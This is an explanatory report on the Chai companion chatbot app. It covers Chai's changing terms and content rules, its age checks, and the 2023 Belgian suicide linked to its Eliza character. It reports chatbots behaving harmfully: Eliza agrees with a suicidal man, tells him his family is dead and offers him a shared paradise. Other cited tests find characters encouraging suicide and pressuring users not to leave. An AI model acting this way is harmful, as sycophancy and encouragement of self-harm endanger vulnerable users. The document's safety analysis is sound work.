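# Chai Research's Terms of Service and Content Rules for the Chai Companion App

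## What the licence agreement allows and forbids, and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

Chai is a phone app for talking with companion chatbots, which are AI programs built to converse as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. William Beauchamp founded the company behind it, Chai Research Corp., in 2021, and its offices are now in Palo Alto, California. In an October 2026 press release, Chai (2026) called itself a social AI company and named as backers CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and AMD Ventures, the investment arm of the chip maker AMD.

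Users create most of the chatbots. A user gives a character a name, a personality and an opening message, then keeps it private or opens it to everyone. Chai's language models produce the character's replies. eSafety's *Chai AI*, a guide to the app from Australia's online safety regulator, reports that users can change a character's personality or the storyline during a chat and rewrite the chatbot's messages. They can also generate images from a written prompt.

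Chai's business depends on holding people's attention. Free users see advertisements, and the App Store listing of May 2026 offered monthly subscriptions at $13.99 and $29.99. Chai's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page with user figures from 1 February 2024, lists 4 million monthly users, who exchanged about a billion messages. The page also advertises that Chai's models increased engagement by 68% over GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. By July 2026, Chai was reporting annual recurring revenue of $100 million (Chai, 2026). Banning a popular kind of role-play would therefore cost the company money, which gives it a financial reason to keep its rules loose.

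Four documents are relevant to what a user may do. The contract is Chai's current licence agreement, the *End User License Agreement* (2026), which a user accepts by downloading the app or any update to it. The privacy policy, which Chai (2026) revised on 2 July, is part of that contract. Chai also publishes an FAQ, which reads as publicity, and a *Safety Center* web page, which describes filters and reporting tools but links to the licence agreement for what Chai prohibits.

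No separate community guidelines are on record. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers July to September 2025, notes that Chai mentioned "not safe for work" (NSFW) material in its terms and policies. That phrase does not appear in the 2026 agreement or in the surviving clauses from 2023. The regulator may have meant the FAQ, or some text that has since disappeared.

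### Two dated texts and a gap

Two versions of the agreement are known. The first, from April 2023, survives in part in Mozilla's *Chai* (2024), a privacy review by the non-profit foundation behind the Firefox browser. The review quotes the clauses on data, user content and the company's rights over that content. The second version, dated 28 July 2026, is complete.

The 2023 and July 2026 texts are 39 months apart, with no dated version between them. In May 2026 the App Store listing still linked to an older page, eula.html, whose wording at that time is unknown. Any difference between the two texts may therefore be much older than July 2026. By June 2026 Chai was already telling users in its Safety Center that the agreement sets out prohibited content in detail. That description fits the present list of defined categories better than the string of adjectives in the 2023 text, so the list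 may predate the July revision.

The July revision came sixteen days after Chai announced that the app was going through Apple's App Store review. The agreement says its content rules are meant to comply with safety regulation, and it names Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. The timing alone does not show that the revision and the review were connected.

### From a string of adjectives to six categories

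Both texts regulate "Contributions", the agreement's word for anything a user creates, posts or sends in the app. A user makes thirteen promises about them. Twelve are word for word the same in 2023 and 2026, and they deal with matters such as copyright, spam, harassment, privacy and laws that protect minors. Only item 6 differs. In 2023 the user promised that nothing in a Contribution was "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, violent" or otherwise objectionable, with Chai as the judge. In 2026 the user promises to comply with section 7, the content policy, which prohibits six kinds of material:

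- 7.1: sexually explicit images and videos of any kind
- 7.2: depictions of minors in explicit sexual conduct, including synthetic ones
- 7.3: material that encourages, promotes or gives detailed instructions for terrorism, mass-casualty events or violent extremism
- 7.4: material that encourages, promotes or gives usable instructions for suicide, self-injury or severe eating disorders
- 7.5: sexually explicit images of real, identifiable people, or detailed text about them, without their documented consent
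- 7.6: gratuitous, shocking or highly exploitative depictions of real or highly realistic violence, and instructions for making dangerous weapons

Section 8 restricts the app to adults and warns that they may encounter or generate adult-oriented content, including "mature themes and fictionalized violence". Such content must be fictional and must not fall into any of the six prohibited categories. Section 9 requires users to report violations.

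These three sections appear to have been added to an older document. The clauses in section 11, on liability, are still numbered 8.1 and 8.2, and those in section 12, on warranty, are numbered 9.1 to 9.5, so both sets are off by three. The name "Chai AI" also appears only in sections 7 and 8, while the rest of the contract uses Chai Research Corp. or "the Licensed Application". This is an inference, since the section numbers of the 2023 text are not known, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both clues.

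The new sections also cover more than the old item did. Item 6 concerned what users contributed, while Section 7 also prohibits generating certain material, and on Chai the company's own models do most of the generating. eSafety's guide warns that sexual and violent content may appear "unexpectedly or unprompted". If a character produces a prohibited passage that the user did not ask for, the agreement does not settle whether the user, the character's creator or nobody has broken the rule.

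### Five cases under both texts

The effect of the change is easiest to see by applying each version to the same material.

| Case | Permitted in April 2023? | Permitted in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit text between fictional adults | No: "lewd" under item 6 | Yes: outside all six categories |
| A sexually explicit image | No: "lewd" under item 6 | No: 7.1, without exception |
| Explicit text about a real person who has not consented | No: items 3, 6 and 10 | No: 7.5, and still items 3 and 10 |
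| Violent fiction | No: "violent" under item 6 | Yes, unless it falls under 7.6 |
| A character that encourages self-harm | Unclear: no item names it, though Chai could find it objectionable | No: 7.4 names it |

The 2026 agreement is more permissive than the 2023 one for ordinary adult fiction, where two rulings change from no to yes, even though Chai introduces section 7 in the language of strict prohibition. It is stricter on self-harm, where one ruling changes from unclear to no. None of the thirteen items in the 2023 agreement mentioned suicide, so the ruling depended on what Chai considered objectionable.

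Violent fiction remains the hardest of the five to judge. A depiction breaches 7.6 only if it is both gratuitous, shocking or highly exploitative, and real or highly realistic in its violence. A sword fight in a fantasy story is clearly allowed, but a long, clinical description of torture in a realistic crime story might not be. The agreement has no test for when written violence counts as "highly realistic", a phrase that seems to be meant for images.

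The 2023 text classed explicit writing about a real person as lewd even if that person consented. Section 7.5 now allows such writing with consent, but section 8 requires all adult-oriented content to "remain strictly fictional", and it is unclear whether a story about a real person meets that condition. The consent exception has no effect on images, because section 7.1 prohibits all explicit images.

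### Chai's argument against censoring its users

The 2023 rulings in the table describe the contract, not the app as people used it. In its FAQ, Chai says users can have any chat they want: "Anything you like!" It says that, unlike many rivals, it "does not censor its users", because it believes in a democratic platform where users decide where their chats go, and because their creativity drives the whole service. Chai put this into practice with the NSFW setting, a switch that allowed adult content in a chat. Chai still had the FAQ up in September 2025.

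The argument has some force for private fiction between an adult and a machine, because no other person takes part and a user who has turned on adult content can hardly complain about seeing it. It is weaker when strangers wrote the characters or the company tunes the models for engagement, since users then only partly control where the chat goes. It also doesn't explain the contract. The last known text of item 6 made users promise not to send anything lewd while Chai was inviting them in its FAQ to turn on adult content, so users who acted on the FAQ were in breach of the agreement.

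Evidence from the period suggests that Chai only partly enforced the old rule. In early 2024 Mozilla found disturbing themes of violence and abuse in the app, although the most recent known agreement at the time excluded anything "violent". But Chai told eSafety that it removed pornographic images when users reported them and banned the accounts responsible. It also said it had confirmed 504 user reports about pornography from July to September 2025 as breaches of its terms. eSafety did not test the companies' answers. If Chai's are accurate, its practice in 2025 was already close to the distinction section 7.1 now makes between explicit pictures and explicit text, and the 2026 agreement mostly brought the contract into line with that practice.

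### Conflicts in the rules of 2026

Section 7 does not prohibit explicit text between fictional adults. But Chai states in its Safety Center that its models and safety systems refuse to generate restricted material, "including sexually explicit content", and does not distinguish between pictures and text.

The two can be partly reconciled, because a company may build a product that does less than its contract permits. On that reading, a user who writes an explicit scene breaks no rule but has no claim to an explicit reply, and the "mature themes" of section 8 stop short of explicit sex. But the same Safety Center page offers a filter to "hide explicit messages", which would be of little use if the models produced none. The filter also seems to reverse the older arrangement. According to the FAQ, adult content could appear once a user had turned NSFW on, whereas the Safety Center describes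 filters that a user can turn on to keep it out. It is unclear whether this is the old switch under a new name. The company's published rules do not establish whether Chai produces sexually explicit text in late 2026.

The licence agreement is narrower than the Safety Center on sexual content involving minors. Section 7.2 covers depictions of minors in explicit sexual conduct, while Chai promises in the Safety Center to refuse any content that sexualises them. Items 9 and 11 of the Contributions list cover some of the remaining content, since they prohibit whatever the applicable law prohibits. Whether the rest is blocked depends on how well the models refuse it.

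Other conflicts come from the twelve promises that nobody revised. In item 4, users promise that their Contributions are not "false, inaccurate, or misleading", an odd condition for an app meant for make-believe. Mozilla's reviewers made a similar complaint about the privacy policy then in force, which required all personal information to be true and complete. They wondered whether a user was allowed to lie to a chatbot. Item 3 requires written consent from every identifiable person in a Contribution. In its App Store listing, however, Chai invited people to chat with their favourite celebrity and to create characters "whether they exist in reality" or only in the imagination. Under a literal reading of item 3, a user who accepted the invitation without the celebrity's written consent was breaking the contract. Chai surely does not enforce these items literally, but they let it find a breach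 in almost any account.

### Penalties, and who looks for violations

The agreement has three penalty clauses. Under section 6, breaking any of the thirteen promises may lead to suspension or termination. Under section 7, breaching the content policy will lead to immediate termination of the account, preservation of the data and possibly a report to the police. Under section 16, the user's rights end automatically and without notice if they fail to comply with any term. This includes failing to report a violation they see, because section 9 requires users to report violations.

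Section 7 does not grade violations by severity. It states the same penalty for an explicit drawing of a fictional adult as for material showing child abuse, though the words "potential reporting" may leave some discretion. The agreement does not provide for a warning or an appeal.

How often Chai applies these penalties depends on who monitors for violations. Chai says in section 20.3 that it "strictly enforces" the content policy, but in section 10 that it has "no obligation to monitor" Contributions. The two statements are compatible if the first means only that Chai acts on violations it learns of. Chai does some monitoring, including scanning user messages for self-harm content, but the contract gives users no right to expect it. Section 9 places the only firm duty to watch for violations on users.

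Chai had few resources for enforcing its rules strictly in 2025. It told eSafety that it had the equivalent of 6.5 trust and safety staff, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on that work. Besides the 504 confirmed reports about pornography, Chai counted 28 about self-harm and 8 about child sexual exploitation worldwide over the three months. The app had carried about a billion messages a month in early 2024, so the low total of 540 confirmed reports is probably due more to users seldom reporting violations than to violations being rare.

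### What Chai may do with users' content

Users keep ownership of their Contributions, but section 10 gives Chai a very broad licence to them that is perpetual, irrevocable, transferable and free of charge. Chai may publish, sell, edit and advertise with the material, including the user's image and voice, and may pass the same rights to others. Users also waive their moral rights, such as an author's right to be named. Mozilla's reviewers found the same grant in the 2023 text and took it to mean that the company could do whatever it wanted with people's chats.

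Whether the licence covers private chats is less certain than Mozilla assumed. The definition of a Contribution is broad enough to include a message to a chatbot, but the grant applies to material that a user "posts" or makes accessible by linking a social media account, and a private message may not count as a post. The privacy policy suggests a narrower practice. It says Chai processes personal data to run the service, improve its models, market the service, meet legal duties and handle legal claims. Chai removes personal identifiers before it trains models on conversations. This closed list of purposes is hard to reconcile with a licence "for any purpose", although both are formally part of one contract. For someone who has written a popular public character, the broad licence is the one that matters, and it lets Chai keep using the character after its author leaves.

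The privacy policy has otherwise improved since Mozilla's review. In February 2024, Mozilla reviewed a policy from March 2021 that did not mention the contents of chats, and could not confirm that every user could delete their data. It also counted 58 trackers within a minute of use and gave the app its "Privacy Not Included" warning. The 2026 policy covers chats and model training and lets users in every country delete their accounts, although Chai may keep data for up to five years after deletion, or longer for legal claims.

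Under section 10, the licence is void for any Contribution that violates section 7. This provision refers to the content policy, so the two were probably added together. Through it, Chai disclaims any rights in prohibited material. Taken literally, it also removes Chai's contractual permission to store material that section 7 commits the company to preserve, so Chai would need another legal ground for keeping that material.

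### Liability and governing law

Section 11 limits the damages a user can recover from Chai. The company is liable if it acts intentionally or with gross negligence. It is liable for slight negligence only if it breaches an essential duty of the contract, and damages then cannot exceed what was foreseeable and typical for such a contract. The limits do not apply to "injuries to life, limb, or health".

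This exception matters more than the rule for a companion chatbot, because the gravest harm alleged against such apps is injury or death. A claimant would still have to prove that Chai breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm, but the cap would not then apply. Under a separate waiver in Section 10, users agree not to sue Chai over their own Contributions. As worded, the waiver does not cover characters written by other people or, it seems, the replies of Chai's models.

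Any such dispute would fall under California law, according to section 19 of the 2026 agreement. *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), a consumer complaint filed in Belgium in June 2023, cites a different clause in Chai's general conditions, under the heading "Terms of Service", which gave users from EU member states the law and the courts of their place of residence. The two clauses do not establish that Chai later withdrew this protection, because the "Terms of Service" may have been a separate document from the licence agreement, and the clauses that Mozilla copied from the April 2023 licence agreement include none on governing law.

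## Who may use the app, and how age is checked

Under section 8 of the July 2026 licence agreement, a user must be 18 or older, must be a legal adult where they live, and must have "provided accurate age verification". The first two conditions usually coincide, but an 18-year-old in Alabama, where adulthood begins at 19, meets only the first. The third is harder to interpret because Chai names no method of verification in the agreement. A user who was never asked for proof of age has confirmed providing verification that Chai did not request, unless ticking a box counts as verification.

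### The change from 17+ to 18+

In spring 2023 the app was rated 17+ on both Apple's App Store and Google Play. *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), filed with Belgium's data protection authority on 15 April, reproduces both listings. The consumer complaint of June 2023 gives the same age limit. 17-year-olds, who are minors in Belgium and most other countries, could therefore use the app, although many of its characters were set up for erotic role-play.

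The earliest dated statement of an 18+ limit comes almost three years later, in a press release of 9 March 2026 in which the company called itself Chai AI. Chai AI (2026) described the requirement as already in force, so the change came at some point between June 2023 and March 2026. The American App Store listing of May 2026 and the German one of June both show an 18+ rating.

The contract may have changed at a different time from the store ratings. The surviving parts of the April 2023 agreement contain no age clause. eSafety later asked Chai what it did about users below the minimum age in its terms, so the terms had set one by September 2025, but the regulator's findings do not give the number.

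### Minors on the app in 2022 and 2023

The strongest evidence that minors used Chai comes from the company. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder, told the *Cambridge Independent*, a local English newspaper, in October 2022 that the app had about 100,000 users a day and that they were "mostly teenagers", half of them in the United States. Dewitte and De Ketelaere quote the interview in their complaint to show that Chai's management knew how young its users were.

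The remark is limited evidence because Rialan gave no breakdown by age and "teenagers" includes people of 18 and 19. The English text of the complaint is also an informal machine translation, so the wording may not be exact. Even so, an audience of mostly teenagers seems unlikely to have consisted mainly of people old enough for a 17+ app. If the teenagers were spread evenly from 13 to 19, more than half of them would have been under 17.

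The complainants found no age check at installation or first use. When a conversation turned sexual, the app asked the user to confirm that they were of age by switching on the NSFW setting, and the chat became sexual as soon as they did. Because the same tap declared the user's age and unlocked adult content, anyone who wanted the content had a reason to make the declaration. In another chat, the user told the character that they were 13, and the conversation stayed sexual.

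These findings come from people who wanted the regulator to act against Chai, and they rest on a few tests. A chatbot's replies vary between conversations, so the chat with the supposed 13-year-old shows that the failure could happen but not how often it did. The missing age check is firmer evidence, since other new users of the same version would presumably have seen the same screens. The complaint also includes screenshots from Discord, a chat platform, of discussions about minors on the app, but nobody can confirm the ages of the people in them.

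Chai had some warning of this problem, because two months before the complaint Italy's data protection authority had blocked Replika, a rival companion app, partly for asking new users for a name, an email account and a gender without checking their age. The complainants argued that the same reasoning applied to Chai, because it could not get valid consent to use children's data without knowing who the children were.

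In February 2024, Mozilla found that people signed up for Chai with a Google or Facebook account. Neither company limits its accounts to adults, so signing up this way did not show that a user was an adult.

### Ratings and self-declaration up to March 2026

Chai's practice had hardly changed by the third quarter of 2025. According to eSafety, the company and three competitors relied on app store ratings, users' self-reported ages, or both. Apple devices enforced store ratings at the time only if someone had switched on parental controls, so the ratings did not block teenagers whose parents had not done so.

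Chai also took no action when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three companies told the regulator that they permanently banned or suspended such users. This failing is more serious than a weak age check at sign-up because Chai had already identified these users as minors. When its software flagged characters as inappropriate for children, Chai removed them from its public feed and default search. This made them harder to find, but Chai did not report blocking minors from chatting with them.

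The one estimate of how many children the app reached comes from a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, in which 1% had ever used Chai. That would be about 25,000 children, based on eSafety's population figure of 2.5 million, though only about 20 respondents had used the app.

In its March 2026 press release, Chai AI still described the existing safeguards as self-attestation during sign-up and store ratings, which it called "robust". Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, said the same month that none of the four services had had any meaningful age checks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also said, in *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, that ticking a box would not satisfy the new laws on chatbots.

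### Checks by the app stores

In its March press release, Chai announced a plan for stronger age checks, using the age-verification tools built into Apple's and Google's operating systems, region by region, as the two companies made them available. By November 2026, Chai was also telling users in its Safety Center that where app stores verify age, the store must confirm that a person is an adult before they can download the app.

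These are two separate controls. In the first, the store establishes the account holder's age and blocks minors from downloading the app. In the second, the app, once installed, gets the user's age category from the operating system. My Mobile India's *Apple Rolls Out New Age Verification Tools* reports that Apple's version of the second control, the Declared Age Range API, also tells the app how the age was verified, which matters because a checked document is much better evidence than a birthday the user typed in. Chai's Safety Center mentions only the download check, so it is unclear whether the second control is in use.

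Either control can show that an account belongs to an adult, but not that the adult is using the phone, so a child who borrows a parent's unlocked phone passes without doing anything. A check made only at download would also miss people who installed the app before the store began checking.

This method costs an adult nothing and does not require sending sensitive documents to Chai's own servers. Apple or Google still has to determine the person's age somehow, but many people already trust those companies with payment details and would probably rather deal with them than with the maker of a role-play app.

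### Selfies and identity documents

Chai's other checks go through Persona, an identity verification company that also works for OpenAI and Reddit. According to the Safety Center, a user can take a selfie, from which software estimates whether they are over 18, or submit a government-issued photo ID. Chai does not explain whether users may choose between the two methods, or what happens to someone who fails the selfie check. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona may ask ChatGPT users for one or both, depending on the country.

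A selfie check estimates a person's age from their face and compares the estimate with a threshold. It works well for people far from the threshold but badly for those near it. If the software is often wrong by three years, a 16-year-old could pass as 19 when the threshold is 18. Raising the threshold to 21 would stop that teenager, but it would also turn away many 19- and 20-year-olds, who would then need another way to prove their age. Every service that uses selfie checks has to make this trade-off. Chai publishes neither its threshold nor its error rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many 16- and 17-year-olds pass the check.

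An identity document is better proof because it gives a date of birth, but a teenager can pass with an older sibling's card if nobody compares the photograph with the person presenting it. With both methods, as with the store checks, an adult can complete the check and then hand over the phone.

Checking documents or faces puts users' privacy at more risk than a store check does. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts that documents and face scans make verification more reliable, but notes that they also require users to hand over a good deal of sensitive personal information. On Chai that information could be unusually sensitive, because it might connect a legal name or a face to someone's sexual or emotional conversations. The risk would be much smaller if Persona deleted the images quickly and told Chai only whether the user had passed. Chai does not say in its Safety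 Center whether Persona does this.

### A subscription as an age barrier

Chai requires a paid subscription in some regions and lists this requirement under age assurance in its Safety Center. Australia is the only confirmed case. Chai told eSafety that it had stopped offering free access there as of 8 March 2026, a day before most of the country's new rules on age-restricted material took effect. People could still download the app but had to subscribe before chatting. In a press release the following day, Chai AI called the subscription "an additional layer of verification" that it might require wherever Apple's and Google's tools were unavailable.

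Payment is weak proof of age because teenagers can pay with debit cards, app store gift cards or a parent's account. Section 2.1 of the licence agreement also lets other accounts connected through Family Sharing, Apple's system for sharing purchases within a household, use the app. Section 8 still bars minors, but the payment would not reveal that a minor in the household was using the app.

The payment barrier keeps out children without money and may deter others who fear a parent will see the receipt. eSafety counted the move to a paid service among the positive developments since it had questioned the companies. But by September 2026 its guide to the app described Chai as a paid service with a free trial, and a trial delays the payment that the barrier depends on.

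Australia's rules set a higher standard for age assurance. Under the codes described in eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, the method must be "accurate, robust, fair and reliable". A payment alone could hardly meet that standard, because it does not measure age. This does not by itself put Chai in breach, because the operator of a companion chatbot can also comply by preventing it from generating the restricted material.

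Adults who show their age by subscribing have to pay for it. In June 2026 the cheapest subscription in the German App Store was €6.99 a week, or about €30 a month if renewed every week, while a monthly plan cost €14.49. A price of €6.99 is not much of an obstacle for a teenager. The subscription is the only one of these checks that brings Chai revenue, so the company has a reason to prefer it to better evidence of age.

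### Where the checks apply

Chai does not name the regions where it requires a subscription or those where the stores check age. The second group may include Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Utah and Louisiana, whose rules Apple's tools are meant to meet, according to My Mobile India. In February 2026, Apple announced tighter checks on downloads of adult apps in Australia, so new users there may now face both a store check and a subscription.

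Germany might also have restrictions on free use. The American listing of May 2026 had a sentence inviting people to start chatting "all for free", and the German listing a month later had the same sentence without those words. This is weak evidence, since Chai may have revised the text between the two dates. Both listings showed the download as free.

It is even less certain which users the Persona checks cover. Chai states without qualification that it uses age assurance to confirm that its users are adults, which seems to include everyone, but it does not say that a user must pass a check before the first chat. That statement would also be true if Chai checked only new accounts, only users in certain countries or only people whose age was in doubt. A parent in a country without store checks therefore cannot assume that a child who installs Chai will have to prove their age.

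Outside testing has not shown whether Chai's new age checks work. The only hands-on test of its age controls on record is the Belgian one from April 2023, when the app did not check age at installation. eSafety collected answers but did not test them, and they mostly concern the period before the new checks.

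## The 2023 death in Belgium and the rules on self-harm

The best-documented death linked to Chai is that of a man in his thirties who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a Chai character named Eliza. Better age checks would have made no difference, because he was an adult. The Belgian newspaper La Libre published the first report, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here*, on 28 March 2023.

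The newspaper called him Pierre and his widow Claire, partly to protect their two young children. Pierre was a health researcher. Claire said he had become anxious about the climate roughly two years earlier. He put his doctoral thesis aside, read obsessively about global warming, withdrew from his family and became very religious. By the end he saw no human solution and placed his hopes in technology and AI.

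Claire found the conversations on his computer and phone after his death, and La Libre read them. They began as a rational discussion of subjects such as overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied that they were dead. The chatbot also told him that he loved Eliza more than his wife and that he and Eliza would live together "as one person, in paradise". Pierre suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity through AI. Their last exchange was openly about his wish to die, and Eliza did not direct him to help.

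Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who put the family in touch with the newspaper, also read the chats. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), she said that the conversation continued as if nothing had happened after the word "suicide" came up. She later filed a complaint against Chai, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with what the newspaper printed.

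### How far the chats explain the death

Claire was convinced that her husband would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist who had seen him occasionally thought so too. Their view carries some weight because both knew him, but no one can establish from a single case what would have happened otherwise.

Pierre's difficulties began before he used the app. About a year before his death, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. Other evidence points towards the chatbot, Eliza. In their last exchange, Pierre said he had been suicidal once before, after what he took to be a sign from Eliza. If he remembered correctly, their conversations were part of that earlier crisis.

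Journalists at the Flemish broadcaster VRT had known of the case for weeks but decided not to interview the widow. Tim Verheyden explained in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* that they had asked about earlier psychological problems, psychosis and medication, and that the family's intermediary had dismissed the questions as intrusive. He also noted that La Libre had printed only a very small part of six weeks of chats, and thought the excerpt showed at most that the chatbot did not stop Pierre.

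The chatbot's published replies told a frightened man that his family was dead and offered him a shared life in paradise. It is reasonable to conclude that the conversations made his condition worse. The evidence does not establish that they were the only cause of his death, or that he would have lived without them.

### GPT-J, not ChatGPT

Some of the first reports named the wrong product. La Libre's introduction referred to "ChatGPT technology", and The Brussels Times repeated the mistake in its headline, *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023). On 29 March the paper corrected its statement that OpenAI had developed the technology. The model was a version of GPT-J, a freely available language model from the research group EleutherAI, that Chai had trained further.

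Chai's founders, William Beauchamp and Thomas Rialan, told Vice (*'He Would Still Be Here'*, 2023) that they had tuned the model over several rounds, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the replies people prefer. Rialan said it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

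This may help explain Eliza's replies. People tend to enjoy agreement and affection, so a model tuned to please them can learn to offer both, even to someone whose beliefs are becoming dangerous. The logs fit that explanation but do not prove it. The original model, GPT-J, may also have contributed. Dewitte and De Ketelaere cited an April 2023 study that found a high degree of toxicity in it.

It is also unclear who wrote Eliza. According to Vice, Chai's default character was named Eliza, but searching the app also brought up several user-made Elizas. De Ketelaere suspected that the people who built characters on the platform had manipulated Pierre. Her technical account should be treated with some caution, because she described the setting as the "dark web" although anyone could download Chai from Apple's or Google's app store.

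### The crisis notice and the press tests

Journalists at De Standaard, a second Belgian newspaper, tested the app before Chai introduced any warning. *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) describes how they created a character called Shirley and posed as a depressed person. A few replies tried to cheer them up, but moments later others encouraged suicide. The app never showed a warning or suggested a helpline, though Chai had already built a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could switch off. The journalists had made the character themselves and reported only one such conversation, but their test shows that the problem was not confined to Eliza.

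De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot of the conversation. He replied that the bots were meant to be friends and that his very small team was working hard to make the app safe. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new crisis notice, which he said had been live since Monday, apparently 27 March, the day before La Libre published its story.

Beauchamp told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the notice once it heard of the death. He said that whenever a user discussed something unsafe, the app would now show a helpful text underneath, as Twitter and Instagram did. In his example, a user asked a character what it thought of suicide and received a helpline number and a mildly disapproving answer.

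Motherboard, Vice's technology desk, then tested the app by explicitly asking for help with suicide and still received very harmful content on the subject. This is unsurprising, because the notice appears under a message and does not change what the model writes. A user could therefore see a helpline number and a dangerous answer on the same screen.

### Two complaints in Belgium

Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, and De Ketelaere complained to Belgium's data protection authority on 15 April 2023. A consumer complaint to the economy ministry followed on 3 June. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte presents the two complaints as parts of one effort and says that both focused on Chai's lack of a process for dealing with the risks to its users.

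The April complaint relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The complainants argued that the law obliges a company to identify and address the risks of its data processing, including physical harm as well as loss of privacy, which is why the complaint covered a suicide. Dewitte and De Ketelaere concluded that Chai had apparently made no such analysis, mainly because its privacy policy did not mention one. The omission is suggestive, but a company can assess risks without publishing the result. They also dismissed the crisis notice as an "apparently ineffective" patch, based on Motherboard's test. They asked the authority to investigate, to restrict Chai's data processing at least temporarily, and to impose a fine.

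The June complaint used Belgian product safety law, which requires producers to ensure that what they sell is reasonably safe. *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* expresses "strong doubts" that Chai had assessed the risks before putting the app on the market. It adds that Chai advertised its chatbots as friends, yet its website, terms, privacy statement and store listings did not adequately warn of false, sexual or violent messages. The complainants conceded that no technical standard for chatbot safety existed and relied on European guidelines instead, so officials would have had to decide what counted as reasonably safe for a chatbot.

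Dewitte also explains why they chose Chai over its rivals. He argues that because outsiders built the characters, Chai had made them partly responsible for safety while rewarding them for engagement. Chai ranked characters by user engagement and average conversation length, which supports the point about rewards. The point about safety is only partly right, because Chai trains the model and can filter every conversation, so the company always had the most effective controls.

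No outcome of either complaint is public. The Belgian Data Protection Authority may still have acted on the complaint it received, because it can publish decisions without naming the parties. *Beslissing 90/2025* (2025), for example, refers to the complainant as X and the defendants as Y1 to Y3. A decision about Chai published this way could be hard to recognise.

### From no named rule to section 7.4

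The surviving clauses of the April 2023 licence agreement do not mention suicide or self-harm. Section 7.4 of the July 2026 agreement bans material that encourages either one or gives usable instructions for it.

The replies in De Standaard's test would clearly breach this rule. Eliza's are harder to classify. A promise of life together in paradise is not an instruction, and read alone it might not count as encouragement. Its meaning depends on Pierre's earlier talk of sacrifice, so a moderator who saw only one reported message could easily miss the breach. Section 7.4 also does not require a character to discourage suicide or mention a helpline, so a reply that passively accepts a user's plan may not breach it.

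The penalty is badly suited to a user in crisis. Telling a character about suicidal thoughts does not breach section 7.4, but a suicidal person who gets a character to produce instructions for self-harm may have generated prohibited content, for which the stated penalty is immediate loss of the account. Chai does not say whether it makes exceptions. Suddenly cutting off someone who depends on a chatbot may also be dangerous. Vice reported that some Replika users had mental health crises after the app's maker restricted erotic role-play.

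### How the protocol works

The self-harm protocol that Chai publishes in its Safety Center is the more useful protection. Software scans every user message in real time for self-harm content. If it finds any, the system either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer reply that does not reinforce harmful behaviour. If the user expresses an intention to self-harm, the app also shows a notice referring them to crisis services.

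Refusal and replacement are the main improvements since 2023 because they change the reply itself. If they work, a user who asks the question Motherboard asked should no longer receive a dangerous answer with a helpline number below it. The Safety Center also links to a directory of helplines in more than 175 countries, but it lists emergency numbers only for Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom.

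Chai's published protocol leaves out several details that determine how well it works. Chai does not give the scanner's error rate or explain whether the scanner reads each message alone or with the earlier conversation. It describes scanning users' messages but not the characters' replies, though it says separately that its models and safety systems are designed to refuse self-harm content. This omission matters when a character introduces the dangerous idea, as Eliza did by telling Pierre that his family was dead. The protocol also does not mention any human review or follow-up after a notice appears.

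### Indirect wording, role-play and long conversations

Scanners have the most trouble with people who do not state their intentions plainly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, reports that newer chatbots respond much better than older ones to direct statements such as "I want to end it", but that detection remains unreliable in other simulated conversations with young people. In one test it describes, a chatbot produced harmful content 44% of the time for a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. Pierre's language of sacrifice and paradise was also often indirect, and a scanner trained on plain statements might have missed much of it.

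*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes an experiment closer to Chai's product. Experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages, some more explicit than others, to five companion apps and classed more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky.

On Chai, a message about suicide may be a line of dialogue in a role-play, which is less common with an ordinary assistant. If the scanner treats every dark scene as an emergency, users will see so many notices that they stop reading them. If it makes allowances for fiction, a person can disclose a real intention in a character's voice and get a reply that just continues the story.

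A character's personality can also make the replies worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps and general-purpose models with fictional users at different stages of a suicidal crisis. The worst single result came from a bully character talking to an elderly widow who was planning suicide. Across all conditions, companion apps produced 1.6 to 4.8 times as many "red flags" (the study's measure of harmful responses) as general-purpose models.

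The same study casts doubt on how much a better scanner would achieve. The companion apps fully recognised the crisis in 49.4% of cases, against 92.7% for the general models, but harmful replies remained common even after an app had recognised it. The quality of Chai's replacement reply therefore matters as much as the scan.

Long conversations spread the warning signs over many messages, each of which may look harmless. They also give a character more time to fall into agreeing with the user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika in extended conversations with simulated users, while another program checked that each user stayed in character. The researchers judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. Replika frequently mirrored or normalised what users disclosed, including self-harm, when it should have redirected them.

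Some companion apps also make it harder to end a conversation. The *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that some characters expressed hurt or confusion when users wanted to leave and asked them to justify leaving. Such replies can encourage a user to stay in the chat when a crisis notice is directing them to a helpline.

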